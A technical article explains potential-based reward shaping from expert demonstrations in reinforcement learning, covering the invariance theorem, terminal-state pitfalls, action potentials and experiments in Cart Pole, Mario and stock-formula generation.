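# Reward shaping from expert demonstrations

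## Shaping rewards, potential functions and the guarantee they carry

Reward shaping from demonstrations is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Demonstrations are recordings of a human or another agent performing a task, each stored as a sequence of states, usually with the actions taken. A designer uses them to build a potential function, Φ, which assigns each state (or each state and action) a number meant to measure how promising it is. During training, the agent receives the ordinary task reward plus a shaping reward based on changes in Φ.

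Reward shaping exists because of sparse rewards. A designer can usually tell when a task is finished, but often has no good way to score the steps before that. The task reward then stays at zero or some other constant almost everywhere and changes only at success or failure. Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that all unsuccessful attempts earn the same total. The agent therefore has nothing to guide it until it reaches the goal by chance, and after the first success it still has to work out which of its many steps mattered.

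An agent that simply copies a demonstration inherits the demonstrator's mistakes and has no reason to improve on them. Shaping instead uses the demonstration as a hint about where to explore, while the task reward is meant to keep defining success. Whether a given shaping reward leaves the task unchanged is a mathematical question, and it has an exact answer for the simplest kind of potential.

### Policies, returns and values

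The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return on one run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a reward counts for less the later it comes.

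The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from there under some policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. A star marks the values under the best possible policy, V* and Q*. Anyone who knew Q* could act optimally by taking, in each state, the action with the highest Q*, and so many algorithms learn estimates of it. The best known, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each step from s to s′:

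Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one that includes the reward just received.

A small example shows most of what can go wrong. From a start state S, the agent can take a short route that reaches the goal in 3 steps or a long one that takes 6, and it can't turn back on either. Entering the goal gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode; every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the +1 is discounted twice on the short route and five times on the long one, so Q(S, short) = 0.9² = 0.81 and Q(S, long) = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The short route is therefore optimal, and any shaping scheme that makes the long route optimal has changed the task.

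### Why a plain bonus is dangerous

An obvious way to help an agent learn is to give it a small reward for anything that looks like progress, but such rewards can produce unintended behavior. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), one shaping reward that seemed reasonable led the agent to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

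The learning algorithm worked correctly in such a case. Suppose a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 0.5, a step away has no penalty, and γ = 0.9. An agent three steps from a +1 goal that goes straight there collects 0.81 for the goal and about 1.36 in bonuses, or 2.17 in all. An agent that steps forward and back forever collects 0.5 on every second step, or 0.5/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63 in all, so circling is the optimal policy for these rewards. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the early failures of shaping partly to this pattern, in which the agent is rewarded for entering a region and not penalised for leaving it.

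### The invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell published the remedy in 1999. It amounts to charging for departures. The shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor the task uses. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes Φ as a topography over the states: the agent earns by climbing and pays for descending, and no closed tour yields a net gain. The theorem states that adding F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. This property is policy invariance. It does not require Φ to be sensible. A potential drawn from a random number generator qualifies too, as long as its values stay within finite limits.

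The proof is mostly cancellation. Over the first three steps of a run the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount. After N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) is left, and in a task that never ends the first of these terms shrinks to nothing. The agent's total shaping reward is therefore −Φ(s₀), a number fixed before it takes its first action. In terms of values,

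Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Every action available in s loses the same amount, so the ranking of actions does not change. For any policy, optimal or not, the shaped return from a given start differs from the true return by the same constant, so the ranking of policies also stays the same. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, extended the result to policies that choose actions at random with learned probabilities.

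In the two-route world, setting Φ(S) = 1 lowers the short route's total from 0.81 to −0.19 and the long route's from 0.59 to −0.41. The potentials of the states along the way cancel, so they don't affect these totals.

The theorem also has a converse. Any shaping reward that is not equivalent to a difference of potentials changes the optimal policy of some task, so no other form is safe without assumptions about the transitions and the task reward. A designer who knows the task well may be able to use another form safely, but would be relying on that knowledge rather than on the theorem.

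### Episodes that end

Most reinforcement learning experiments end at a goal, a failure or a time limit, so the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. It depends on where and when the agent stopped, which the agent controls. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped reward for entering the first is 1000γ and for the second 100 + 10γ, so the first is higher whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, as practically every discount factor in use does.

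Even with a single goal, a nonzero potential at the goal can change which route is best. Giving the goal a potential c has the same effect as adding γc to its reward. If c = −2 in the two-route world, the reward for arriving becomes 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the agent does better to arrive late. The long route is worth −0.47 and the short one −0.65.

It follows from the sum that Φ(s_N) should be set to 0 in whatever state the episode ends. Grześ had earlier proposed making the whole shaping reward of the last step zero instead. In the 2017 paper, he explains that this fails because the same imbalance can occur one step earlier, in the states that lead to the terminal ones. The 1999 paper had dealt with the shaping rewards in goal states but not with the potentials of those states, which are part of the previous step's shaping reward.

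Time limits are easy to overlook. When the designer ends episodes after a fixed number of steps, the last state can be any state. Its potential must count as zero in that episode, but it keeps its ordinary value in episodes where the agent passes through it. A potential learned from demonstrations is normally nonzero everywhere, so the programmer has to set the final potential to zero explicitly.

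This rule makes the size of Φ matter. On the step into the goal, the shaping reward is 0 − Φ(s), so the agent loses the potential it had built up. If Φ is 3 just before the goal and the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the final step gives a total reward of −2. The rewards still add up correctly over the long run, but an agent in its first hundred episodes has too little experience to rely on that.

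### Shaping as a choice of first guess

Wiewiora showed that, for a learner with a table, shaping is the same thing as starting from different numbers. Take two Q-learners. The first begins with values Q₀(s,a) and receives shaping rewards. The second receives none but begins with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). Feed both the same sequence of experiences and let Δ be the change accumulated so far in each table entry, equal for both at the outset because it is zero. On the next step the first learner's correction is

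r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′,a′) + Δ(s′,a′)] − Q₀(s,a) − Δ(s,a)

and the second's is

r + γ max [Q₀(s′,a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′,a′)] − Q₀(s,a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s,a)

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every a′, it can be taken out of the maximum, which makes the two expressions identical. By induction, the two tables always receive the same updates and differ by Φ(s). The learners also behave alike if they choose actions using only the differences between Q-values in a state, as the greedy, ε-greedy (greedy with an occasional random action) and common soft-max rules do.

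This result means that for a small discrete task, a programmer can write Φ into the table and skip the shaping rewards. A potential is a first guess, which experience gradually overwrites. The invariance theorem guarantees that the optimal policy stays optimal, but it doesn't bound how long the agent takes to find it, and wrong demonstrations can use up a finite training budget. A potential can also do harm just by being too low. Wiewiora notes that if the initial values lie below the true ones, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal even once, while optimistic initial values in a deterministic world keep that time polynomial.

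The equivalence may not hold with neural networks. Xiao and colleagues extended it to soft Q-learning, a variant that also rewards randomness in the policy, but only for tables. A network learns by gradient descent, which is sensitive to its starting weights, and an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. For most methods that use demonstrations on robots, shaping is therefore a separate tool from initialisation, and the intuition of a first guess applies to it only loosely.

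### The ideal potential

If the potential is a first guess at the value of each state, the best guess is the true optimal value, Φ = V*. The shaped value of an action then becomes Q*(s,a) − V*(s), which is exactly zero for an optimal action and negative for every other. In the two-route world V*(S) = 0.81, so the short route has a shaped value of 0 and the long route −0.22. Even more usefully, the agent receives the whole −0.22 as soon as it takes the wrong turn, so it would not have to finish the route to learn that it had made a mistake. The first state on the long route is five steps from the goal and has a value of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so the shaping reward for stepping onto it is 0.9 × 0.66 − 0.81 ≈ −0.22.

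Okudo and Yamada (2021) state in *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* that V* is the best potential for speeding up learning, but that it is not available until learning is over. Demonstrations provide indirect evidence about where V* is high, because a competent demonstrator spends its time in states from which success is near or likely. The methods for turning demonstrations into potentials can all be read as attempts to approximate V* or Q* from this evidence, though few were designed with that in mind.

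Even a perfect potential can fail to help if the Q-values are initialised badly. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a Q-learner the exact V* on a 25-by-25 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. With all Q-values initialised at −1 or +1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With zero, it converged fast but took much longer to settle, because actions it had never tried looked as good as the optimal ones it had found. A slightly pessimistic initial value, only 0.01 away from zero, fixed this.

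This happens because the shaped rewards are all zero or negative when Φ = V*. If every Q-value starts at +1, the value of each action falls when the agent tries it, even if the action is optimal, so the agent has to try them all. If every Q-value starts at −1, the value of the first action it tries can rise above the others, even if the action is poor, and the agent keeps repeating it. In both cases, the initial Q-values prevent the agent from using perfect guidance.

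### Potentials that depend on the action

Demonstrations often carry more information about actions than about states: here the expert turned left. A potential over states cannot express that directly. Wiewiora et al. (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended potentials to pairs of states and actions and proposed two ways of turning them into rewards. The first, look-ahead advice, pays

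F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum cancels as before, but what remains at the front is now the potential of the first state and action together:

Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a)

Different actions in the same state lose different amounts, so the ranking of actions can change. This works against the designer's intent, because an action with a high potential, the one the designer wanted to recommend, loses the most.

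Suppose an expert took the short route and the designer sets Φ(S, short) = 1 and Φ(S, long) = 0. The shaped values are 0.81 − 1 = −0.19 for the short route and 0.59 for the long route. An agent that learns these values perfectly and picks the larger one will avoid the action the expert demonstrated. The action correction fixes this by adding the potential back when the agent chooses, so it picks the action with the highest Q_shaped(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

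| Scheme at S | Short route | Long route | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.81 | 0.59 | short |
| State potential, Φ(S) = 1 | −0.19 | −0.41 | short |
| Action potential, no correction | −0.19 | 0.59 | long |
| Action potential, with correction | 0.81 | 0.59 | short |

The correction also guides the agent early in training. When the learned values are all zero, Q_shaped + Φ is just Φ, so the agent starts by preferring the demonstrated action. Without the correction, it starts with no preference and then learns the wrong one. Omitting the correction loses both the guarantee and the early guidance, and the omission is easy to miss in code because the shaping reward itself looks correct. If the potential also changes during training, the potential terms are harder to track, and at least one published proof of invariance for that case contains an error.

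The second scheme, look-back advice, adds Φ(s,a) − Φ(s₋,a₋)/γ to the reward, where s₋ and a₋ are the previous state and action. Over an infinite run, the discounted sum of these additions reduces to a term for the previous pair, which the current choice cannot affect.

Adding Φ back is simple for a learner that compares Q-values. Policy-gradient methods need a correction designed for them, because they adjust a policy's parameters directly, in whatever direction raises the measured return, instead of comparing Q-values. Xiao and colleagues showed that over an episode ending at time T, look-ahead advice changes the return measured from time t by γ^(T−t)Φ(s_T,a_T) − Φ(s_t,a_t), which biases the gradient. Subtracting the whole change removes the bias but also the advice, so the agent learns exactly as it would have without shaping. They therefore used an actor-critic method, in which a learned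 estimate of value guides the policy updates, and added the missing Φ(s,a) back there.

### When small progress earns a penalty

A step that makes progress can still earn a negative shaping reward, because proofs of invariance concern the sum of the rewards and not each one alone. For example, if γ = 0.99 and a step raises the potential from 0.500 to 0.504, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.504 − 0.500 ≈ −0.001.

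Müller and Kudenko, who build on earlier work by Grześ and Kudenko, give the general condition. With a positive potential, a rise of δ from a state s earns a negative reward whenever

δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

At γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.005 when Φ = 0.5 and about 0.009 when Φ = 0.9. Because the threshold grows with Φ, the penalties gather near the goal, whereas the paper places them mainly in states of low potential at the beginning of an episode. If a potential climbs evenly from 0 to 1 over 250 steps, it rises by 0.004 at each step. The first 99 steps earn a positive reward, but from the 101st on, each step brings a small penalty, which grows with each step. The potential rises this way in long robot tasks with a smooth measure of progress. With a negative potential, the fault reverses and small steps backwards earn a reward.

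Dropping the γ makes the shaping reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is positive whenever the potential rises, but it also removes the small penalties that make the sum cancel. The agent in effect receives an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) for each state it enters, so it gains by lingering where the potential is high. In the two-route world, suppose the five intermediate states of the long route have a potential of 0.9 and all other states have zero. The correct formula leaves the short route's value at 0.81 and the long route's at 0.59. Without the γ, the long route's value rises to 0.96, so the agent takes it.

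One remedy, used by Müller and Kudenko, keeps the shaping formula but replaces the potential Φ with an exponential, b^Φ, where b is 32 in their experiments. Whether a rise in Φ earns a positive reward then depends only on the size of the rise, not on the starting potential. For γ = 0.99 and b = 32, the threshold is about 0.003, so the step from 0.500 to 0.504 now earns about +0.02 before any rescaling. Rises below 0.003 still earn a penalty, and where Φ starts below about 0.29, the original potential has a lower threshold. Müller and Kudenko also prove that no potential with arbitrarily small changes can give every shaping reward the right sign.

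Müller and Kudenko's main proposal addresses a related mismatch, the one that caused the problem with V* on the grid. Before any learning, all Q-values equal some Q_init, and the first update raises an entry only if the total reward for the step exceeds (1 − γ)Q_init. The constant part of the task reward and the initial values can therefore outweigh the shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko add the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which shifts every reward by b except on the last step. If r is the constant reward per step, choosing b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r makes the first update raise the Q-value exactly when F is positive. This doesn't help with small rises in potential, where F is already negative.

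Because terminal potentials must stay at zero, the shaping reward on the last step includes the whole constant. With a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and initial values of zero, b is 1, and the agent receives a shaping reward of roughly +20 whenever an episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out.

On a grid where only reaching the goal gave a reward, Müller and Kudenko tried initial values of −1, 0 and +1, using distance to the goal as a perfect potential and shifting it by various amounts. Learning converged within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the initial value. With a reward of −1 per step on the same grid, again only the matching shift could converge, but not in all five runs. Some runs learned very quickly, while others didn't learn at all because they had settled on returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

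They then tried two standard control problems with a neural-network learner, averaging ten runs. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns +1 per step, the agent did better than the unshaped one with shifts of zero or below and much worse with positive shifts. In Mountain Car, where the agent rocks a car out of a valley at −1 per step, it solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and did best with 1, the value the formula gives. These results are decent support for the shift on small problems. But all of these experiments used the exponential with base 32, and the paper reports no comparison with the plain potential, so it is unclear how much the penalties on small rises slow an agent in practice.

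The same analysis limits how large a potential should be. Since the agent loses Φ(s) on entering the goal, the potential has to stay below the goal reward (adjusted for the initial values) for the first success to register as a success. Müller and Kudenko's 2026 system learns a potential from the judgements of a model that compares images. They restricted the learned score to the range from 0 to 0.9, with a goal reward of 1, and set it to zero in terminal states, so the reward for the step into the goal is always at least 0.1.

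## Similarity to recorded actions: Cart Pole and Mario, 2015

A direct way to get a potential from a demonstration is to compare the agent's current state with the recorded ones. If the demonstrator pushed left in a similar state, pushing left gets a high potential. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues built such a potential in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping* (2015) and tested it on a pole-balancing task and a public remake of Super Mario Bros. They assume that the designer has a task reward, possibly very sparse, as well as the recordings. The recordings are meant to steer exploration without limiting how good the agent can become.

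### A potential from the nearest recording

Brys and colleagues measure the similarity between the agent's state s and a recorded state s_d with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 when the two states coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. They rescale every state variable to run from 0 to 1 and use the same width in every direction, so the formula reduces to

g(s,s_d) = exp(−d²/2σ)

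where d is the straight-line distance between the two states. The potential Φ(s,a) is the highest similarity between s and any recorded state in which the demonstrator took action a. If the demonstrator never took a anywhere near s, it is close to zero.

Suppose the state is a position in a corridor from 0 to 1, and the demonstrator went right at 0.2 and 0.5 and left at 0.8. The agent stands at 0.4. The nearest "right" is 0.1 away and the nearest "left" is 0.4 away, so with σ = 0.02 the potentials are exp(−0.01/0.04) ≈ 0.78 for right and exp(−0.16/0.04) ≈ 0.02 for left. Other widths give very different numbers:

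| σ | Φ(0.4, right) | Φ(0.4, left) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The gap between the two actions guides the agent. With the narrowest curve, the recordings give almost no guidance at a position only 0.1 away. With the widest, going left looks nearly as good as going right. Brys and colleagues used σ = 0.2 in Cart Pole and 0.5 in Mario, and they note that a designer has to tune the width for each task. The curves are wider than these values suggest because σ in this formula is a variance. In Cart Pole, the standard deviation is √0.2 ≈ 0.45, almost half the range of each variable.

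The width σ does not affect which action has the highest potential. Similarity depends only on distance, so it is always the action in the nearest recording. In the corridor, the preference switches from right to left at 0.65, halfway between the recordings at 0.5 and 0.8. An agent that followed Φ alone would therefore be a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar stored example and copies its answer. The number of times an action was recorded does not matter either. If the demonstrator went left once at 0.4 and right twenty times at 0.41, left still has the higher potential at 0.4.

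### Shaping, initialising or both

Because the potential depends on the action, Brys and colleagues use the look-ahead form of shaping, F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a). They also set the starting Q-values to the potential, Q₀(s,a) = Φ(s,a). An agent with these starting values prefers demonstrated actions from its first step, whereas with shaping alone it must first experience some transitions. They combine the two because, they argue, learning can quickly erase the starting values, and shaping helps maintain the preference.

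The Cart Pole experiments used both initialisation and shaping, but the Mario experiments used only initialisation because adding the shaping reward had made the results worse. The Mario curves labelled "shaping" therefore come from agents that never received a shaping reward.

The shaping reward also gives an agent little or no bonus for continuing to follow a demonstration. An agent earns up to γ when it switches from an undemonstrated action to a demonstrated one. If it then keeps following the demonstration, its potential stays near 1, so it earns about 0 per step with γ = 1, as in Cart Pole, and would lose about 0.1 per step with γ = 0.9, as in Mario.

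In *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) raise much the same objection to fixed potentials over states and actions. They wanted an agent to reuse a policy from a related task, and found that a fixed potential worked less well than one that changes during training, although they left those results out of the paper. Initialising Q with the fixed potential helped early performance, but not dramatically.

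### HAT and its summary of the demonstrator

The rival method in the 2015 experiments was Human-Agent Transfer (HAT), introduced in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability* (Taylor, Suay and Chernova, 2011). HAT first trains a classifier on the recordings to get a rule for choosing an action in any state. The agent then learns from the task reward with this rule as a guide.

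Taylor and colleagues tried three ways of guiding the agent with the rule. The value bonus adds a constant B to the Q-value of whichever action the rule selects, and forces the agent to take that action for the first C episodes. The extra action lets the agent choose to follow the rule, and the agent learns the value of this choice like that of any other action. Probabilistic policy reuse makes the agent follow the rule with a probability that decreases over time.

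They tested HAT in Keepaway, a simulated soccer game in which three players keep the ball from two opponents for as long as possible. The player with the ball can hold it or pass to one of two teammates. An experienced human player recorded 20 episodes, less than three minutes of play, and the classifier condensed them into four rules that predicted the person's choices with over 87% accuracy. Without demonstrations, the agents needed 13.5 simulated hours to learn to keep the ball for an average of 14 seconds per episode. With the value bonus they needed 10.1 hours, with the extra action 8.6, and with policy reuse 7.9.

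HAT also helped agents when the teacher played poorly. Taylor and colleagues had one person play at about five times normal speed, and then with one of the two passes disabled. The player's average episode fell from 10.5 seconds to 4.3 and 5.2 seconds, respectively. Agents that learned from these recordings through policy reuse improved more slowly than agents that learned from the same person's normal play, but they still collected more reward over the 30 hours than agents without demonstrations. Their final performance did not differ significantly from that of agents with the normal recordings. These results come from ten trials per condition and only three teachers, but they would be fairly hard for a new method that promises robustness to beat.

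The value bonus is a potential, with Φ = B for the action the rule selects and 0 for the rest. Taylor and colleagues likewise describe it as equivalent to a change in the starting values or a shaping reward. HAT's bonus and the Gaussian potential therefore differ mainly in shape. HAT's classifier selects an action in every state, and that action gets the same bonus everywhere, including in states the demonstrator never visited. The Gaussian potential fades with distance from the recordings. Brys and colleagues call these the global and the local use of demonstrations.

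A classifier and the Gaussian potential handle a demonstrator's mistake differently. Suppose the demonstrator went right at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 but mistakenly went left at 0.4. A classifier that ignores rare exceptions gives the bonus to "right" along the whole stretch. The Gaussian potential for "left" is 1 at 0.4 and exceeds the potential for "right" between 0.35 and 0.45. With very few recordings, the classifier does worse because it has too little data to find the boundary between actions, yet it applies the full bonus for its predicted action across the whole state space.

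### Balancing a pole

Brys and colleagues compared four agents. The first used plain Q(λ)-learning, a form of Q-learning that passes each correction back to recently visited states. The second added the Gaussian potential to this, and the third added HAT's value bonus instead. The fourth did no reinforcement learning and copied the demonstrator using a decision tree built with the C4.5 algorithm. For each type of demonstration, they made 10 recordings and ran 10 trials with each, for 100 trials per condition. Because those trials share only 10 recordings, the error bars may understate how much the results vary from one recording to another.

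In Cart Pole, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The demonstrator was a reinforcement learning agent with a near-optimal policy that made a random move 5% of the time. A recording of 128 steps, about six of them random, was enough for the Gaussian agent to learn much faster than plain Q(λ)-learning. HAT did worse than the Gaussian agent because 128 steps were too few for the decision tree to extract a meaningful policy.

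They then varied the length of the recording from one step to 4,096. The decision tree on its own came close to optimal only with the longest recordings. The Gaussian agent did so with recordings orders of magnitude shorter, and Brys and colleagues say that two recorded steps can be enough. This is possible because the potential acts as a nearest-neighbour classifier. One recorded push to the left and one to the right divide the four-dimensional state space along a flat boundary midway between them, and pushing left on one side and right on the other can balance a pole if the boundary lies in a good place. Few tasks have such a simple solution, so the result is weak evidence of how many steps a harder task would need.

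With the longest recordings the order reversed, and both HAT and the plain decision tree beat the Gaussian agent. Brys and colleagues attribute this to the random moves. A recording of 4,096 steps contains about 205 of them, and since the task has only two actions, roughly half would be wrong. Each wrong move makes the potential favour the wrong action in similar states, while the decision tree smooths out these errors. They compare this with earlier work by Sammut and colleagues, who trained a decision tree on flights by human pilots and found that it flew much more smoothly than the pilots did.

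However, the errors in this experiment suit a decision tree because they are random and average out. If a demonstrator made the same mistake every time in the same situation, the tree would learn it, and HAT would give that mistake the full bonus.

The comparison with HAT is also limited because Brys and colleagues tested only the value bonus, with B = 1 and no episodes in which the agent had to follow the rule. Taylor and colleagues had used B = 10 and 100 such episodes, and had moved on to policy reuse after their first experiment. The value bonus is the fairest match for a method that also works through values, and Brys and colleagues chose their settings based on preliminary experiments. But the results don't establish that the Gaussian potential beats HAT in its strongest form.

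*Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2015) compared Gaussian shaping with a potential from inverse reinforcement learning in Cart Pole and two other small tasks. It found that the Gaussian version speeds up learning by capturing local information, but the potential from inverse reinforcement learning can be more resilient to bad demonstrations.

### Mario and four demonstrators

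The Mario experiments tested demonstrators who played worse than the agent could learn to. The agent runs through a level, gaining points for things such as finishing and finding coins, and losing points when hurt. It has 12 actions, each combining a direction (left, right or neither) with whether to jump and whether to run. It observes only four yes-or-no facts, such as whether Mario is on the ground, and the relative position of the nearest enemy. This gives 7,072 states, few enough for a table of Q-values.

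Each demonstration was a single run through the game by one of four demonstrators:

| Demonstrator | Average points |
|---|---|
| Poorly trained reinforcement learning agent | 962 |
| Hand-written program | 1,250 |
| Human player | 1,924 |
| Near-optimal reinforcement learning agent | 2,619 |

The hand-written program always moved right and chose at random between walking, jumping, and jumping while running. In every case, the agent with the Gaussian starting values matched or beat the others in both average score during training and final score after 1,000 episodes. With the poorest demonstrator, it learned much faster than plain Q(λ)-learning. HAT gained a little at the start and then performed the same as the plain learner.

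A demonstrator's score was a poor guide to how well a decision tree could copy its actions. The tree did best with the hand-written program, which scored only 1,250, and worst with the human, who scored 1,924. Brys and colleagues explain that people react slowly and inconsistently in this game, whereas the program's behaviour is easy to summarise. The agent's limited state probably adds to the problem. It does not include the gaps and walls that make a person jump, so many of the recorded jumps have no visible cause.

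Even so, the human recordings helped the Gaussian agent, which used them as starting values for individual states and could correct each value separately through experience. This is good evidence that imperfect demonstrations can speed up learning with a small table of values. However, *Learning from demonstration for shaping through inverse reinforcement learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016) later reported that its own method outperformed earlier demonstration methods in Mario.

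### What remains of the guarantee

Brys and colleagues write that poor demonstrations cannot compromise optimality because of the guarantees of reward shaping, and they cite the extension of the theorem to potentials over states and actions. As Behboudian and colleagues restate, that extension holds only with the action correction, which Brys and colleagues do not describe in the 2015 paper. They state only that the look-ahead formula preserves the order of policies.

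Starting from Q₀ = Φ does not make up for the omission, so the algorithm as written can learn a bad policy from a good demonstration. The agent prefers the demonstrated actions at first, but the shaping reward then moves each Q-value towards its true value minus Φ. In the two-route world, if the expert took the short route, the Q-values would start at 1 for short and 0 for long and end at −0.19 and 0.59. The agent would therefore follow the expert at first but end up taking the long route. If the demonstrator had wrongly taken the long route, the final values would be 0.81 for short and −0.41 for long, and the agent would end up taking the short one.

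Yet the Cart Pole agents reached near-optimal policies. Perhaps the code contained a correction that the paper doesn't mention. The wide Gaussian may also have limited the damage. Potentials can change the ranking of actions only if they differ between those actions. A balancing agent pushes left and right in similar states, so both actions often have a potential near 1.

The Mario agents, by contrast, used only the starting values. For a learner that stores its values in a table, starting from Φ(s,a) is equivalent to look-ahead shaping with the correction, by the same algebra that Wiewiora used for state potentials. The starting values don't affect the values the agent eventually learns, so the claim about poor demonstrators holds in this respect. The equivalence also offers another explanation for why adding the shaping reward made things worse in Mario. Brys and colleagues suspect the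 agent's incomplete view of the game, but shaping without the correction would also do harm by working against the demonstrated actions.

Even with starting values alone, Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the best policy only if its learning rate shrinks over time and the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The Mario experiments used a constant rate of 0.01 and left most of the level out of the state, so they met neither condition. Brys and colleagues also ran policy-transfer experiments on nearly the same set-up, in which agents with different kinds of guidance settled on policies of different quality. They attributed this to the incomplete state. Early guidance can therefore affect where such an agent ends up. The finding that poor demonstrators did no lasting harm in Mario is an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

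### Matching formulas instead of measuring distance

A Gaussian over distance makes sense when similar numbers mean similar situations, as they do for the angle of a pole. *Learning from Expert Factors* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with a problem where numerical distance doesn't measure similarity. Its agent writes formulas that predict stock returns from prices and trading volumes, known in finance as alpha factors. The agent builds each formula one symbol at a time, in a notation that puts each operator after its inputs, so "high low Mul" means the day's highest price times its lowest. The demonstrations are formulas written by experts.

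The task reward is the information coefficient, the average correlation between the predictions and the market's later movements. It comes only when the formula is complete.

To measure the distance between formulas, a program has to turn their symbols into numbers. In the paper's list, the opening price is symbol 22 and the closing price is symbol 23, so the two are treated as almost identical although they mean different things to a trader. A misplaced operator can also change a formula's meaning while leaving it numerically close to the original.

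Zhao and colleagues therefore count exact matches instead of measuring distance. When the agent has written t symbols, the potential is the share of all runs of t symbols in the expert formulas that exactly match what it has written. The shaping reward is the change in this share when the agent adds a symbol.

Take a library of just two formulas from the published collection that inspired the paper's demonstrations, and leave out the markers for the beginning and end:

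- high low Mul 0.5 Pow vwap Div
- close open Sub high low Sub 0.001 Add Div

The two expert demonstrations contain 16 symbols in total, of which 2 are "high", so an agent that starts with "high" has a potential of 2/16 = 0.125. They contain 14 pairs, 2 of which are "high low", so adding "low" raises the potential to 0.143. Only 1 of the 12 triples is "high low Mul", so adding "Mul" next lowers the potential to 0.083, a shaping reward of −0.06. If the agent instead follows "high low" with a symbol that neither expert used there, the potential falls to 0, a reward of −0.143. The agent can lose reward even when it follows an expert exactly, but it loses more when it departs from both.

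The method requires γ = 1. With a smaller discount factor, the agent would gain by finishing early. At γ = 0.9, for example, a five-symbol formula with an information coefficient of 0.050 beats a six-symbol one with 0.055, because 0.9 × 0.055 = 0.0495. In the paper's tests of five discount factors on one stock index, γ = 1 gave the best results. Zhao and colleagues also subtract a running average of past rewards at every step to steady training. When that average is positive, each extra symbol slightly lowers the total reward, which seems to bring back some of the preference for short formulas that γ = 1 was meant to remove.

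Zhao and colleagues offer a proof that their shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the proof omits the potential of the final state. Every episode ends, and the method as described does not set that potential to zero, so with γ = 1 the agent keeps the final match share as a bonus. In the two-formula library, an exact copy of the seven-symbol formula would end with a potential of 1/4, whereas most of the information coefficients the paper reports lie between 0.01 and 0.07. The bonus for copying a formula would be much smaller in a library of 130, the number that worked best in the experiments, but it would still favour copies of expert formulas over new ones that predict equally well.

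Exact matching takes less computation than measuring distance, and it also worked better in training. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on six Chinese and US stock indices, with five random seeds each. They report a 9.29% improvement in rank information coefficient, which correlates rankings instead of raw values, over earlier potential-based shaping. Their method also learned faster on every index except the CSI 500, where all the methods performed similarly.

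The gains mostly disappeared on market data from later years. The table compares the information coefficient (IC) of the new method with those of genetic programming, which evolves formulas by mutation and selection, and of AlphaGen and QFR, two reinforcement learning methods without shaping.

| Method | CSI 300, IC | CSI 300, rank IC | CSI 500, IC | CSI 500, rank IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | 0.0445 | 0.0673 | 0.0557 | 0.0665 |
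| AlphaGen | 0.0500 | 0.0540 | 0.0544 | 0.0722 |
| QFR | 0.0588 | 0.0602 | 0.0708 | 0.0674 |
| Exact matching | 0.0571 | 0.0582 | 0.0717 | 0.0730 |

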